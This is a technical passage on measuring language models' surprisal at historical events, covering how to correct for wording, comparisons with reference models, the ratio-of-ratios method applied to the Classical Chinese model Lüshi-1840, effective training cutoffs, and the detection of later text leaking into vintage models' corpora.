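One can score only the end of the description and treat the rest as a prefix, instead of correcting the score of the whole description. For example, in "The first artificial satellite was launched by the Soviet Union", one would score only "the Soviet Union". The surprisal of the words in the prefix then has no direct effect on the result.

However, the model's probability for "the Soviet Union" is now conditional on someone having launched a satellite, which may have been the most surprising part of the original description. The prefix can also make unfamiliar words in the scored part easier to predict. If the prefix contains "Sputnik", for example, a second mention will usually have much lower surprisal.

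The answer can still take several forms. "The Soviet Union", "Russia" and "the USSR" could all complete the sentence, so the probability is split among them. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. One of their examples is a question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water, where the correct option is "whirlpool bath". A model may give much of its probability to "bathtub", which is also right but isn't among the options, and too little to "whirlpool bath". In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but ranked "Canada" higher when "USA" was written as "U.S. of A."

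The obvious remedy is to add up the probabilities of all expressions with the same meaning. If a model gives "Russia" a probability of 0.3, "the Soviet Union" 0.2 and "the USSR" 0.1, the surprisal of "the Soviet Union" is 2.3 bits, while the surprisal of the country under any of these names is 0.7 bits. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the amount of competition by subtracting the probability of each answer option's exact wording from the total probability of all expressions with that meaning, then adding up the differences over all the options. For "the Soviet Union", the difference is 0.4.

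The same paper gives a condition under which competition cannot change the model's choice. If the best option has a probability of 0.5, the runner-up has 0.3, and all strings outside the list have 0.1 together, then adding the whole 0.1 to the runner-up would raise it only to 0.4. This condition is of little use for full event descriptions, because almost all of the probability lies on strings that nobody has scored. The Sputnik description, for example, had a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁶.

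### Several paraphrases

Scoring several paraphrases reduces the influence of any one wording, but the result depends on how the scores are combined. Suppose four paraphrases have surprisals of 80, 84, 88 and 92 bits. Their average is 86 bits. Adding their probabilities and taking the negative base-2 logarithm of the sum gives 79.9 bits, almost the same as for the most probable paraphrase alone.

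Adding the paraphrases' probabilities comes closer to measuring the event under any wording, but no list of paraphrases is complete, so the result is still an upper limit on the event's surprisal. It also depends heavily on whether the list includes the most natural phrasing. The average is easier to compare across events if each has the same number of paraphrases, and the spread between paraphrases indicates how sensitive the score is to wording. In this example, the range is 12 bits, which is more than a thousandfold difference in probability.

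Paraphrases can also avoid new words. "Russia sends a small artificial moon around the earth" would suit a model from 1913 better than a sentence about Sputnik. But without the name it is less specific, so it describes a slightly different event. Paraphrasing also doesn't remove problems that all the versions share. Almost any description of the 1932 election has to name a candidate, and people who know the outcome will write every version.

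Holtzman and colleagues also kept the scored words the same and changed the text before them. They reversed the question about the bar, so that GPT-3 predicted the bar's closing after each possible reason. The log-probability of the closing was about −12 after both "It was 3 AM so" and the version with 3:30. The difference of 4 disappeared because the scored words were identical. However, this method measures how strongly a reason suggests the bar's closing, not how probable the reason is.

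### Dating the words with TLM-1

Duderstadt and Helm used a similar reversal with TLM-1, their model of American English from 1990 to 2019, which learned to fill in hidden year tokens as well as hidden words. When asked directly to fill the blank in "President ... made a speech today", the model always produced "Obama". They instead put each possible name in the blank and had the model predict the year.

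Their method uses Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a word given a year to the probability of the year given the word:

P(word | sentence, year) = P(word | sentence) × P(year | word, sentence) / P(year | sentence)

P(word | sentence) is the prior, the probability of the word before considering the year. TLM-1's prior strongly favours "Obama". To estimate P(year | word, sentence), Duderstadt and Helm fill in the blank with the word, hide the year token, and use the model's probabilities for the thirty possible years. For P(year | sentence), they hide both the year and the word.

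They then replace the model's prior with one that gives the same probability to each word in a feasible set, usually the words with the highest probability in the blank, and zero to all others. The restriction is necessary because some words are typical of a particular year but make no sense in the sentence.

Suppose the prior for "Obama" is 90 times as high as for "Clinton", but the model gives the year 1995 a probability 50 times as high in the sentence with "Clinton" as in the one with "Obama". For 1995, "Obama" is then 1.8 times as probable as "Clinton" with the original prior, but "Clinton" is 50 times as probable as "Obama" with equal priors. In the actual test, Duderstadt and Helm used the four most probable words and recovered each president's term.

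Dividing by P(year | sentence) corrects for the rest of the wording. A sentence about a president posting a message online would suggest a recent year whatever name was in the blank. Within a single year, this term is the same for every name, so it doesn't affect their order. It matters when we compare the same name across several years.

TLM-1's training probably helps explain why the indirect question works better. The year token was hidden 90% of the time, so the model had much more practice at inferring years than at using a given year to predict words. Its best guess was right for 70% of hidden years and 54% of hidden words. Duderstadt and Helm suspect that hiding the year less often would make direct questions more accurate and text dating less accurate, but they haven't tested this.

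The result still depends on which words are counted as feasible. A word outside the set cannot rank first, and a far-fetched word inside it starts with the same prior as an obvious one, which removes any real difference in how plausible they are. The method can be used to measure which names suit a year, but not whether a president was likely to make a speech.

A fill-in-the-blank test also can't separate changes in the world from changes in how people write. Duderstadt and Helm used 25 candidate words for the blank in "The United States is a ... country" and found that "federal" became more probable over time while "young" became less so. They suggest this may reflect growing federal power and an ageing population, but changes in what journalists and academics wrote about could produce the same trends.

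A further problem is that TLM-1 learned from all thirty years at once, so its result for 1995 doesn't represent what someone reading American newspapers in 1995 would have expected. It can associate "Obama" with 2010 because its training data includes text from 2010.

The calculation does not transfer directly to vintage models such as talkie and TypewriterLM, which predict text from left to right. If the year came at the beginning, as it does in TLM-1, the model would have to predict it before processing the event. Luo and colleagues' template avoids this by putting the year at the end. The surprisal of "1957" in that position is the negative logarithm of P(year | word, sentence), with the whole description in place of the word. If researchers scored the year separately from the description and subtracted the year's surprisal after a neutral sentence, the year would no longer distort the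 measurement of the event. For events before the cutoff, the year's score would also indicate whether the model associates the description with the right date.

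## Which model to compare with

Text about some periods is harder for any model to predict, so a rise in one model's surprise curve does not necessarily come from a gap in its knowledge. For example, Liu scored Lüshi-1840, a model of Classical Chinese with an intended cutoff of 1840, on a history of the Qing dynasty. The table below compares its scores with those of Qwen2.5-7B, a modern general-purpose model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The scores are in bits per character, and the last column divides Lüshi-1840's score by Qwen's.

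| Years narrated | Lüshi-1840 | Qwen2.5-7B | Lüshi-1840 / Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1645–1735 | 4.56 | 4.62 | 0.99 |
| 1736–1820 | 4.06 | 4.36 | 0.93 |
| 1821–1840 | 4.67 | 4.32 | 1.08 |
| 1841–1911 | 6.11 | 4.60 | 1.33 |

Qwen has no cutoff near any of these years, yet its surprise falls from 4.62 for passages about 1645–1735 to 4.32 for those about 1821–1840, then returns to 4.60 for later ones. The 1821–1840 passages are easier for Qwen to predict. Lüshi-1840's surprise rises by only about 2% between the same two periods, which on its own would look like ordinary variation. Relative to Qwen's, it has already risen by almost 10%.

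### Measuring how models go out of date

This kind of comparison goes back to *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021), which studied how quickly language models go out of date. The paper tested pairs of models on news articles and scientific abstracts from 2018 and 2019. In each pair, the older model's training text ended in September 2017. The control model had the same architecture and amount of training text, but some of its text came from 2018 and 2019.

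Lazaridou and colleagues considered the older model's perplexity over time unreliable by itself, because some months have longer documents, which raise perplexity. So for each month, they calculated how much higher the older model's perplexity was than the control model's. The table gives the results for the whole test period.

| Test text | Control model's perplexity | Older model's perplexity | Increase (%) | Share of control model's training text from 2018–2019 (%) |
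|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| CustomNews | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0 | 34.8 |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9 | 14.5 |

The increase is largest where the control model had the most text from the test period, so it depends on the control model's knowledge as well as on what the older model lacks. The same is true of any score relative to a reference model.

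The gap between the two models widened from month to month. A version of the older model with 60% more parameters had lower perplexity overall, but the gap still grew at about the same rate. This is weak evidence about vintage models, which are tested on events many decades after their cutoff and can differ in size by far more than 60%.

The older model's predictions worsened fastest for names and numbers, though common nouns accounted for most of the overall trend because they are so frequent. Lazaridou and colleagues also picked out 287 words that were new or much more frequent in the test period, such as "Novichok". The older model's perplexity was 110 on these words, compared with 22 on all words. It was 695 at a word's first appearance in a document and 76 at its second, if the first was still in the model's context. A short event description usually mentions each name once, so the high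 surprise at an unfamiliar name is not averaged with lower surprise at repetitions.

These results also show a limit of comparing with any model trained on later text. The comparison removes difficulties that both models share, such as an awkward sentence or a name rare in every period. It doesn't remove the effect of a new word, which only the reference model has learned. Talkie would probably be more surprised by "Sputnik" than its modern twin, even in a sentence that reported nothing surprising.

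Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, using versions of T5, a Google model that fills in missing parts of a text. They trained one version on news from 2010 to 2018, then had it fill in names and dates removed from news sentences. Its perplexity was 11.68 for those years and 14.37 for 2019–2020, an increase of 23%. A baseline version, not trained on this news, went from 26.11 to 29.22, an increase of 12%. If we take the baseline as a measure of how much harder the later sentences were, the remaining increase is about 10% (1.23 / 1.12 ≈ 1.10).

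That correction may be too large. T5's web text dates from April 2019, so the baseline probably also lacked much of the news from the test period, and part of its 12% increase may reflect missing knowledge.

Dhingra and colleagues also trained nine models, each on one year of news, and scored every sentence with the model for its year. For 2019 and 2020 they had to use the 2018 model, and perplexity rose from 13.62 to 23.30 (71%). Perplexity rose much less for the model trained on all nine years, which had the same cutoff. The rise in a model's surprise therefore also depends on the breadth of its training text before the cutoff.

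Later researchers have used relative perplexity to estimate models' effective cutoffs. For example, the 2026 paper *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* bases its estimate on the month in which a model's relative perplexity on Wikipedia text is lowest.

### Four baselines

The simplest baseline is the model's own average surprise at events before its cutoff. Luo and colleagues used it for their before-and-after ratios, such as 1.30 for TypewriterLM. Both sides of the comparison share the same model size, tokenizer and tuning, but the texts differ, so the ratio also rises if descriptions of later events are harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge.

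Scoring the same texts with a modern reference model, such as the Llama model that Luo and colleagues used, solves this problem. But the models can differ in almost every respect, including size, tokenizer, tuning, and the style and subjects of their training data.

Style matters most when the test texts are old. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, scores some questions by the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. Models trained mainly on text from the late twentieth and twenty-first centuries could do worse than random guessing on fill-in-the-blank questions. The answers were long enough for style to decide the score, and a model could give a modern answer a higher probability than the authentic one. Talkie's base model did best in every category.

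If researchers built a surprise curve from old newspapers instead of modern event descriptions, a modern reference model's surprise would probably be too high for the early decades. The vintage model would then look too good before its cutoff, and its relative surprise would rise too steeply afterwards. Modern descriptions largely avoid this because their style is similar whatever decade they describe.

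A twin has the same architecture and training compute as the vintage model, so neither size nor compute could explain a difference in surprise between the two. Levine and colleagues trained such a twin for talkie on web pages.

The twin still differs from talkie in more than the date of its text. A machine transcribed talkie's books and newspapers from scans, which introduced errors. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Levine and colleagues suspect that transcription errors and the different mix of subjects explain part of talkie's weaker benchmark results.

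Transcription errors probably raise talkie's surprise at descriptions from every decade, so they should have only a small effect on a comparison of before and after. The mix of subjects is a bigger problem, because web pages probably cover the 1990s far more than the 1890s, which gives the twin an advantage that varies with the date of the event.

The closest control is a series of models trained with the same recipe on different corpora. Dividing one model's surprise by another's removes the need for a modern reference. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) built such a series using books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They divided the years 1750 to 1940 into five periods and trained a small model on 10 million tokens from each.

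Every model had its lowest perplexity on unseen text from its own period, and perplexity rose steadily for both older and newer text. A model trained on books from 1880–1910 had higher perplexity on text from 1820–1850, even though that text described nothing after the model's cutoff, so some of the rise after a cutoff may also come from unfamiliar language.

A series of models can also show which words cause a difference in surprise. Fittschen and colleagues compared the five models on a sentence about someone met "in the station at fort wayne". After they adjusted for each model's general level of surprise, the models differed most clearly at "station", which became less surprising once railways had spread in the 1840s and 1850s.

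In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a larger series of twelve models for financial forecasting, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each model has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of text. They report a clear reversal in perplexity at each model's cutoff. They assigned web pages to years by the date a crawler collected them, which keeps later pages out, although a page collected in 2015 may date from the 1990s.

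The main drawback of a series is that each additional cutoff requires training another model from scratch. Yan and colleagues needed about 2,000 hours of processor time on A100 chips for each of their models. Changing only the date is also difficult, because moving a cutoff forward either makes the corpus larger or requires removing older text to keep it the same size, and both can affect the scores.

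### The ratio of ratios

A researcher can combine a model's own average with a reference model. Let M be the surprise of the model under study and R the surprise of the reference model, both in bits per byte or per character. The relative surprisal of a group of texts is

relative surprisal = M / R

and the ratio of ratios compares this quantity after and before the cutoff:

ratio of ratios = (M after / R after) / (M before / R before)

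Rearranging the terms gives

ratio of ratios = (M after / M before) / (R after / R before)

The second form is the model's before-and-after ratio divided by the reference model's ratio for the same texts. A result of 1 means both models' surprise changed by the same proportion.

Suppose a vintage model's average surprise rises from 1.20 to 1.56 bits per byte, while the reference model's rises from 0.90 to 0.99. The vintage model's average has risen by a factor of 1.30 and the reference model's by a factor of 1.10, so the ratio of ratios is 1.18. Over a third of the vintage model's apparent increase is due to harder texts.

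The correction overstates the vintage model's rise in surprise if the reference model's training data contains more about recent decades than earlier ones. Suppose the texts are equally difficult throughout, but the reference's average surprise falls from 0.90 to 0.81 for this reason, which is a ratio of 0.90. If the vintage model's surprise rose by 30%, its ratio of ratios is 1.30 / 0.90, or 1.44. A model whose surprise did not change would get 1.11.

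Llama's curve falls slightly for recent periods, so dividing a vintage model's curve by it would probably make the rise somewhat too steep. The event descriptions come from Wikipedia, which was probably in Llama's training data, so some of Llama's low surprise may come from having memorized the sentences. This would distort the ratio if Llama had memorized recent entries better than older ones.

A reference model with a cutoff inside the test period causes the opposite error. Its surprise also rises, so the comparison understates the rise in the model under study. This may have happened with the T5 baseline.

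Both models must also be compared on the same two groups of texts. Talkie's ratio of 1.41 compares events before and after 1930, while Llama's ratio of 1.42 compares events before and after 2023, so dividing one by the other does not show whether talkie's surprise really rose. A valid correction would need Llama's averages before and after 1930, which Luo and colleagues do not report.

Division also assumes that a difficult text raises both models' surprise by the same proportion. If the difficulty instead adds the same number of bits to both, the ratio changes when it shouldn't. For example, adding 0.1 bits per byte to scores of 1.20 and 0.90 gives 1.30 and 1.00, and the relative surprisal falls from 1.33 to 1.30. Subtracting the scores would avoid this, since the difference stays at 0.30. The problem is smallest when the two models have similar scores.

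The ratio of two perplexities corresponds to a difference in bits, so percentages from different studies can mean different things. The 16% increase in perplexity that Lazaridou and colleagues found on CustomNews is equivalent to about 0.21 more bits per word, a 5% increase in bits.

### Lüshi-1840 and the Qing annals

Liu makes the most detailed use of the ratio of ratios so far. Lüshi-1840 has 983 million parameters and was trained on 12,262 books (1.28 billion characters) in 21 hours on one H100 processor. The paper is a single-author preprint.

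Dating the books was the main difficulty. Scans of English library books usually come with a year of publication, but the open collections of old Chinese texts give at most a dynasty, which is often wrong. Liu first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This rule put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The corpus contained twentieth-century material but very little text from the Qing dynasty, so its coverage in effect ended in 1644.

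For the second corpus, Liu used a modern language model to classify 9,643 books from their titles, catalogue categories, lengths and opening characters. The model supplied only labels, so none of its writing entered the corpus. Liu added another 5,291 books from Buddhist and Daoist canons without dating them individually. Further rules removed duplicate books, as well as paragraphs that mentioned later reigns, publishers or modern scholars.

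The test texts are annals, histories that report events year by year. They include 3,025 paragraphs on 1645 to 1911 from *Qingshi gao*, a draft history of the Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927, and 3,317 paragraphs on 1368 to 1644 from *Ming tongjian*, printed in 1873. Liu dated each paragraph by the year it describes and scored up to its first 256 characters.

The annals should not be in the corpus, because their compilers worked after 1840. But the compilers relied on older court records that the corpus includes, so much of what the annals report is there. The score for a given year therefore depends on how much of that year's record the model was trained on. The annals' prose is also fairly consistent on both sides of the cutoff, because Wu Tingxie drafted all the chapters on 1736 to 1874.

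With Qwen2.5-7B as the reference, Lüshi-1840's relative surprisal in the Qing annals was 0.958 for events up to 1820 and 1.326 for events after 1840. The ratio of ratios is

1.326 / 0.958 = 1.384

The 95% interval is 1.33 to 1.44. Liu calculated it by resampling whole decades, because events in neighbouring years often involve the same people and affairs. It doesn't include the variation that another training run or another history might produce.

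Several checks support the result. Four other modern reference models gave ratios between 1.38 and 1.39, and the chapters by Wu Tingxie alone gave 1.396. When Liu put those four models in Lüshi-1840's place and compared them with Qwen, their ratios were between 0.99 and 1.01. Modern models thus give very similar measures of how difficult the later annals are, though they could all share a bias towards recent events.

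Lüshi-1840's surprise rises gradually, starting before 1840. In the Qing annals, its relative surprisal was lowest for the 1770s, at 0.88, then rose to 1.04 for the 1820s, 1.20 for the 1840s and 1.31 for the 1850s. Liu attributes the early rise to missing records. The court chronicles in the corpus end in 1820 with the Jiaqing reign, because officials did not compile the next reign's chronicles until 1856. A corpus limited to books written before 1840 can therefore still cover the 1830s poorly.

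### Adding the missing court records

To test this explanation, Liu trained several smaller models with 294 million parameters each. One used the Lüshi-1840 corpus. Another used the same corpus plus 34.3 million characters of later text, which included the court records of the five reigns after 1820 and 113 books from 1841 to 1911. This enlarged the corpus by only 2.7%.

The added text lowered the ratio of ratios from 1.326 to 1.159. (The larger model's relative surprisal after 1840 is also 1.326, but that is a different quantity.) If a ratio of 1 means no special surprise at later events, the added text removed about half of the excess.

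The surprise of the model without the additions, divided by that of the model with them, does not depend on Qwen. This ratio stays between 0.99 and 1.02 in every decade from the 1360s to the 1810s. It rises to 1.07 in the 1820s, when the added court records begin, then to 1.09 in the 1830s and between 1.10 and 1.20 from the 1840s on.

A packing error, which left the court records for 1821 to 1861 out of the training text in an earlier version of the extended corpus, provided another check. The model trained on that version had 5% to 10% higher surprise than the final extended model in the 1820s to 1850s, and nearly the same surprise in every other decade. A difference confined to those decades would be hard to explain by anything except the missing records.

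Liu also measured the share of six-character sequences from the Qing annals that occur in the corpus without the additions. The share is 17% for events before 1821. It falls to 13% in the next decade, then to 10% and 9% in the two after that, and is only 2% to 4% from the 1850s on. This decline matches the gradual rise in surprise and suggests that much of the curve reflects how closely the annals overlap with their sources.

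The series is good evidence that missing coverage raises surprise, but it has weaknesses. Liu trained the extended model only once. A second run of the model without the additions gave a ratio of 1.331, close to the original 1.326, so chance differences between runs are probably small. The added court records are also unusually similar to the test text, so adding the same amount of poetry from the 1850s might have had much less effect.

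The ratio of the extended model's surprise to Qwen's still rises, reaching 1.22 after 1900. This could be because the extended model has thinner coverage of the late period than of earlier times. Qwen may also have learned more about the last decades of the dynasty than about the earlier ones, which would inflate the ratio as described above. Liu could not separate these explanations.

A separate test of names shows that coverage also depends on the kind of text. Educated men in imperial China had a courtesy name in addition to their given name, and Liu had models choose each man's courtesy name from four options. Lüshi-1840 was right for 82% of people who died before 1800 and 35% of those born in 1840 or later, while Qwen's accuracy fell only from 73% to 66%. The extended model did no better on the later group than the model without the additions. Court records seldom give courtesy names,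 so adding these records improved the model's coverage of events but not of courtesy names.

### Other causes of a rise

Models of older text can have a ratio above 1 without a cutoff at 1840. The model trained on the first, badly dated corpus had a ratio of 1.09, and so did a small model whose corpus ended in 1644. A version of GPT-2 trained on a collection that includes *Qingshi gao* also had a ratio of 1.09, although it had the lowest surprise of any model on those annals. The ratio was 1.16 for the extended model and 1.20 for SikuGPT2, a model of older Chinese texts.

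Comparing with modern models, whose ratios are close to 1, therefore overstates what is specific to the 1840 cutoff. If the reference were the GPT-2 model trained on the annals, Lüshi-1840's ratio would be about 1.28 instead of 1.38. General familiarity with the period's prose also affects surprise. For the years after 1840, surprise was 17% higher for the model whose corpus ended in 1644 than for the small model with the 1840 cutoff, even though neither corpus was meant to cover those years.

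SikuGPT2 has no known cutoff, because its developers started from a model of modern Chinese and trained it further on an imperial collection first completed in 1782. Its relative surprisal is level from the 1720s to the 1810s and rises from the 1820s, much like Lüshi-1840's. A researcher who saw only the curve might think the model's knowledge ended around 1820. Liu concludes that the shape of a curve alone cannot date a model.

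A change of test text can also produce a false cutoff. The surprise of the model trained on the badly dated corpus jumps at 1644, where its coverage in effect ended, but where the test text also changes from *Ming tongjian* to *Qingshi gao*. *Qingshi gao* has some annals for 1616 to 1643, so Liu could compare the two histories on the same years. The model's relative surprisal there was 1.04 on *Ming tongjian* and 1.27 on *Qingshi gao*, so the jump goes with the change of book rather than the date.

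The English experiments could have a similar problem. Two of the Wikipedia timelines that Luo and colleagues used meet at 1900, close to the cutoffs of GPT-1900 and Mr. Chatterbox. Different editing habits on the two pages could cause a step there. Llama's nearly flat curve makes a large step unlikely, but a modern model may be less sensitive to such differences than a vintage one.

Spelling and punctuation affected the Chinese result too. Lüshi-1840's corpus almost always uses the form 爲 for a very common character, while the annals use 為. Because 為 makes up 1.4% of the characters in the annals up to 1820 but only 0.7% after 1840, it raised the model's surprise more in the earlier part. Liu converted this and seven other variants to the corpus's forms and adjusted the punctuation. Without these changes, the ratio is 1.336 instead of 1.384.

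The rise appears with or without the conversion, but Liu introduced the conversion after a first round of scoring, when he or she may already have seen its effect on the results. Reporting both figures reduces this concern. The conversion has a larger effect on the comparison of levels. For events up to 1820 in both histories, Lüshi-1840's surprise is 1.5% higher than Qwen's without the conversion and 7% lower with it.

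Finally, the ratio does not reveal later text that Liu knows is in the corpus. A search for signs of later material beyond those used in the cleaning rules found at least four whole books that were probably written after 1840, prefaces from 1914 and 1921, and 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in a medical classic. The four books make up only 0.05% of the corpus, which is too little to noticeably lower the average surprise at seventy years of events, and none of the tests of the model would have detected them.

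Even the much heavier contamination of the first corpus showed up in only one test. Liu gave the model trained on that corpus a list of Qing reign names ending with the one in use in 1840. The model's most probable next character was the first character of the following reign name, which did not exist until the 1850s. Lüshi-1840 ranked the same character 203rd.

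## Reading knowledge from surprise: effective cutoffs and leaked text

Surprise scores can help date a model's training data, but they mostly reflect what the data contains a lot of. Liu's tests of Lüshi-1840 missed four later books that a search of the corpus found. So a model's training data can include recent text even when the model's scores suggest that its knowledge ended years earlier.

### Effective cutoffs

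*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the effective cutoff and a way to measure it. Each resource in the training data, such as Wikipedia or a newspaper, has its own effective cutoff, which is the date of the version that best matches the model.

For their main test, they took 5,000 of Wikipedia's most frequently edited articles and collected each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They calculated a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results for each month, and averaged the rest. They then rescaled the monthly averages to run from 0 to 1:

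relative perplexity = (month's average − lowest average) / (highest average − lowest average)

The effective cutoff is the month with a relative perplexity of 0. This measure compares a model's perplexity on versions of an article from different dates. It does not use a reference model, which is less necessary here because neighbouring versions share a subject and most of their wording.

News articles don't have successive versions, so for the *New York Times*, Cheng and colleagues used 500 new articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. They tested only models whose web text ended in 2020 or earlier. Each model's perplexity rose in early 2020, about when its web text ended.

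The Wikipedia results were less consistent. For three models trained only on the Pile, perplexity was clearly lowest on versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. But RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA model, had its lowest perplexity on versions from mid-2019, although its training data includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues indexed nearly 4 trillion tokens of training data and searched for text resembling the test articles. They matched each document to the closest monthly version of the article. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data came from versions before 2023. Most of these older versions came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers rely on. Its files from 2023 contain Wikipedia text from as far back as 2016.

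Developers try to remove repeated documents, but their software often misses copies with small differences. The data for Falcon-RW, another open model, contains two versions of an article on the Qing dynasty that differ only in their reference numbers. Falcon-RW's developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model's perplexity still had a minimum around January 2020 because other sites had copied Wikipedia's articles.

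Removing duplicates can also move the effective cutoff away from the stated one. The Pile deliberately includes its March 2020 Wikipedia copy three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a model trained on a version of the Pile without these repetitions, the minimum was less sharp and came earlier.

The month of lowest perplexity indicates which version of a text was most common in the training data, but the model may still have later knowledge. RedPajama's data includes Wikipedia text from almost four years after its effective cutoff. A few later books in a vintage model's corpus would be even less likely to shift the minimum.

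The method needs only modest resources. The results were stable with 100 articles per month, and models of different sizes trained on the same data had their minimum at the same date. For talkie or TypewriterLM, annual editions of an almanac could replace Wikipedia's monthly versions.

### Verb tense and other signs of the current year

Verb tense gives another estimate of when a model's training data ends. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues gave models the words "In [year] there" for every year from 1950 to 2050 and measured the next word's probabilities. Their estimate is the first year for which the combined probability of "is", "are" and "will" exceeds that of "was" and "were".

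They tested 13 base models and compared the results with the month of lowest perplexity on Wikipedia. The table gives six of the 13.

| Model | End of training data | Lowest perplexity | Year from verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | January or February 2023 | January 2020 | 2021 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 |
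| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |

Across the 13 models, the verb-tense estimate was off by 0.85 years on average and the perplexity estimate by 2.71 years. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the perplexity estimate, because Cheng and colleagues used it to date a model's Wikipedia text rather than all its training data. For the five models trained on the Pile, the perplexity estimate counts as six months too early, even though it exactly matches the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. For the other eight models, the perplexity estimate is off by about four years on average.

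The verb-tense estimate is also coarse, since any date in the right year counts as an error of zero. A version with months, such as "In 2023 May there", had an average error of 0.75 years but dated OLMo2-7B to January 2029.

The year a model states can differ from the year its verb tense implies. When van Adrichem and colleagues used ten different prompts to ask the base version of OLMo2-1B for the current year, its answers averaged 2011 and varied widely. After instruction tuning, the model consistently answered 2023. When they repeated the tuning with every year in the examples moved forward by 200, the model answered 2223, but its verb tense still implied 2022.

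Instructions had a similarly uneven effect. When the system prompt stated a current year, one tuned model repeated that year correctly for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its verb tense matched the target year for only 1.7%. This is further evidence that telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1913 leaves much of its later training in place.

Tests based on events did not recover the current year. Van Adrichem and colleagues replaced the year with an event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". The past tense remained more probable even for events still in the future. They also had models name the latest example of 18 recurring things, such as the host city of the Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for only 4% of prompts, and a real but older answer for 81%. There is probably less text about the last few events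 before a cutoff than about earlier ones, so a model can fail to name a recent event that its training data covers.

Van Adrichem and colleagues scored whole sentences ending in a year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2015". In all six models they tested, the average log-probability rose as the year approached the cutoff and dropped sharply there. Because these sentences report no particular event, the result strengthens the suspicion that the year sentence in Luo and colleagues' template causes some of the rise in their curves.

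### Foresight and leakage

A model may show low surprise at an event after its cutoff because earlier text made the event likely (foresight) or because its training data contains an account written after the event (leakage). The surprise score alone is not enough to tell the two apart, even after correcting for wording.

The details in a model's answer can sometimes show that later text leaked into its training data, as the New Deal laws in talkie's answer did. Levine and colleagues first noticed this leak in an earlier talkie model with 7 billion parameters. They report that the 13-billion-parameter model has also learned some details of the Second World War and its aftermath, including the United Nations and the division of Germany.

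The filter that let these documents through classifies each whole document as anachronistic or not from the short word sequences in it. Later text can get past such a filter if a modern document has the wrong date in the catalogue, or if an old book comes with a modern introduction or footnotes. A few pages of introduction may have little influence on the classification of a long book.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to a dating error. The library's records can list a journal or other series under the year it began, so that every later volume appears to be from that year.

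When asked for the date Czecho-Slovakia was founded, TypewriterLM gave a day in November 1918, almost five years after its cutoff. A passage about the new republic appears in *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. The passage gives a date in October, so the model may have combined several sources or reproduced the date incorrectly.

An earlier version of TypewriterLM also described the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A model with a 1913 cutoff could not have guessed that law's name and year. The likely source was the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789. The released version did not give exactly the same answer.

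A wrong detail is poor evidence that an answer was only a guess, because leaked knowledge can be inaccurate. Talkie dated the Agricultural Adjustment Act to 1935, though Congress passed it in 1933. In an earlier run of Luo and colleagues' tests, the model dated the start of the New Deal correctly but described a law creating a "national economic council".

### The recall test

Luo and colleagues used their HISTORY-EVENT descriptions to test how often models could recall events. They asked each model whether it knew of an event and, if so, what it was and when it took place. They kept only the questions that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a modern Google model, answered correctly. This left 1,744 questions and biased the set towards events that Gemini knows.

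Gemini also judged the vintage models' answers. Under the strict criterion, an answer needed the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the description. The relaxed criterion dropped the year requirement. Correct answers about events before the cutoff measure a model's historical knowledge, and correct answers about later events count as leakage.

| Model | Before cutoff, strict (%) | Before cutoff, relaxed (%) | After cutoff, strict (%) | After cutoff, relaxed (%) |
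|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 2.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| talkie, tuned | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on 287,860 examples | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900, tuned | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

No model recalled more than 0.1% of later events under the strict criterion or 0.9% under the relaxed one. The tuned version of talkie reached 0.9%, or about nine of 1,025 events. TypewriterLM's single strict success may be its answer that the International Labour Organization was founded in Washington in 1919. Luo and colleagues have not yet found a source for that answer in the corpus.

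### Why leaking models score so well

The test gives talkie a strict leakage rate of zero, although Levine and colleagues had already shown that it had learned of New Deal laws. One reason is that the test covers 95 years of events after 1930, while the known leaks concern mainly the 1930s and 1940s. Even the leaks from those decades may come from a small number of documents. A model could have learned a lot about a few later events and still fail almost every question.

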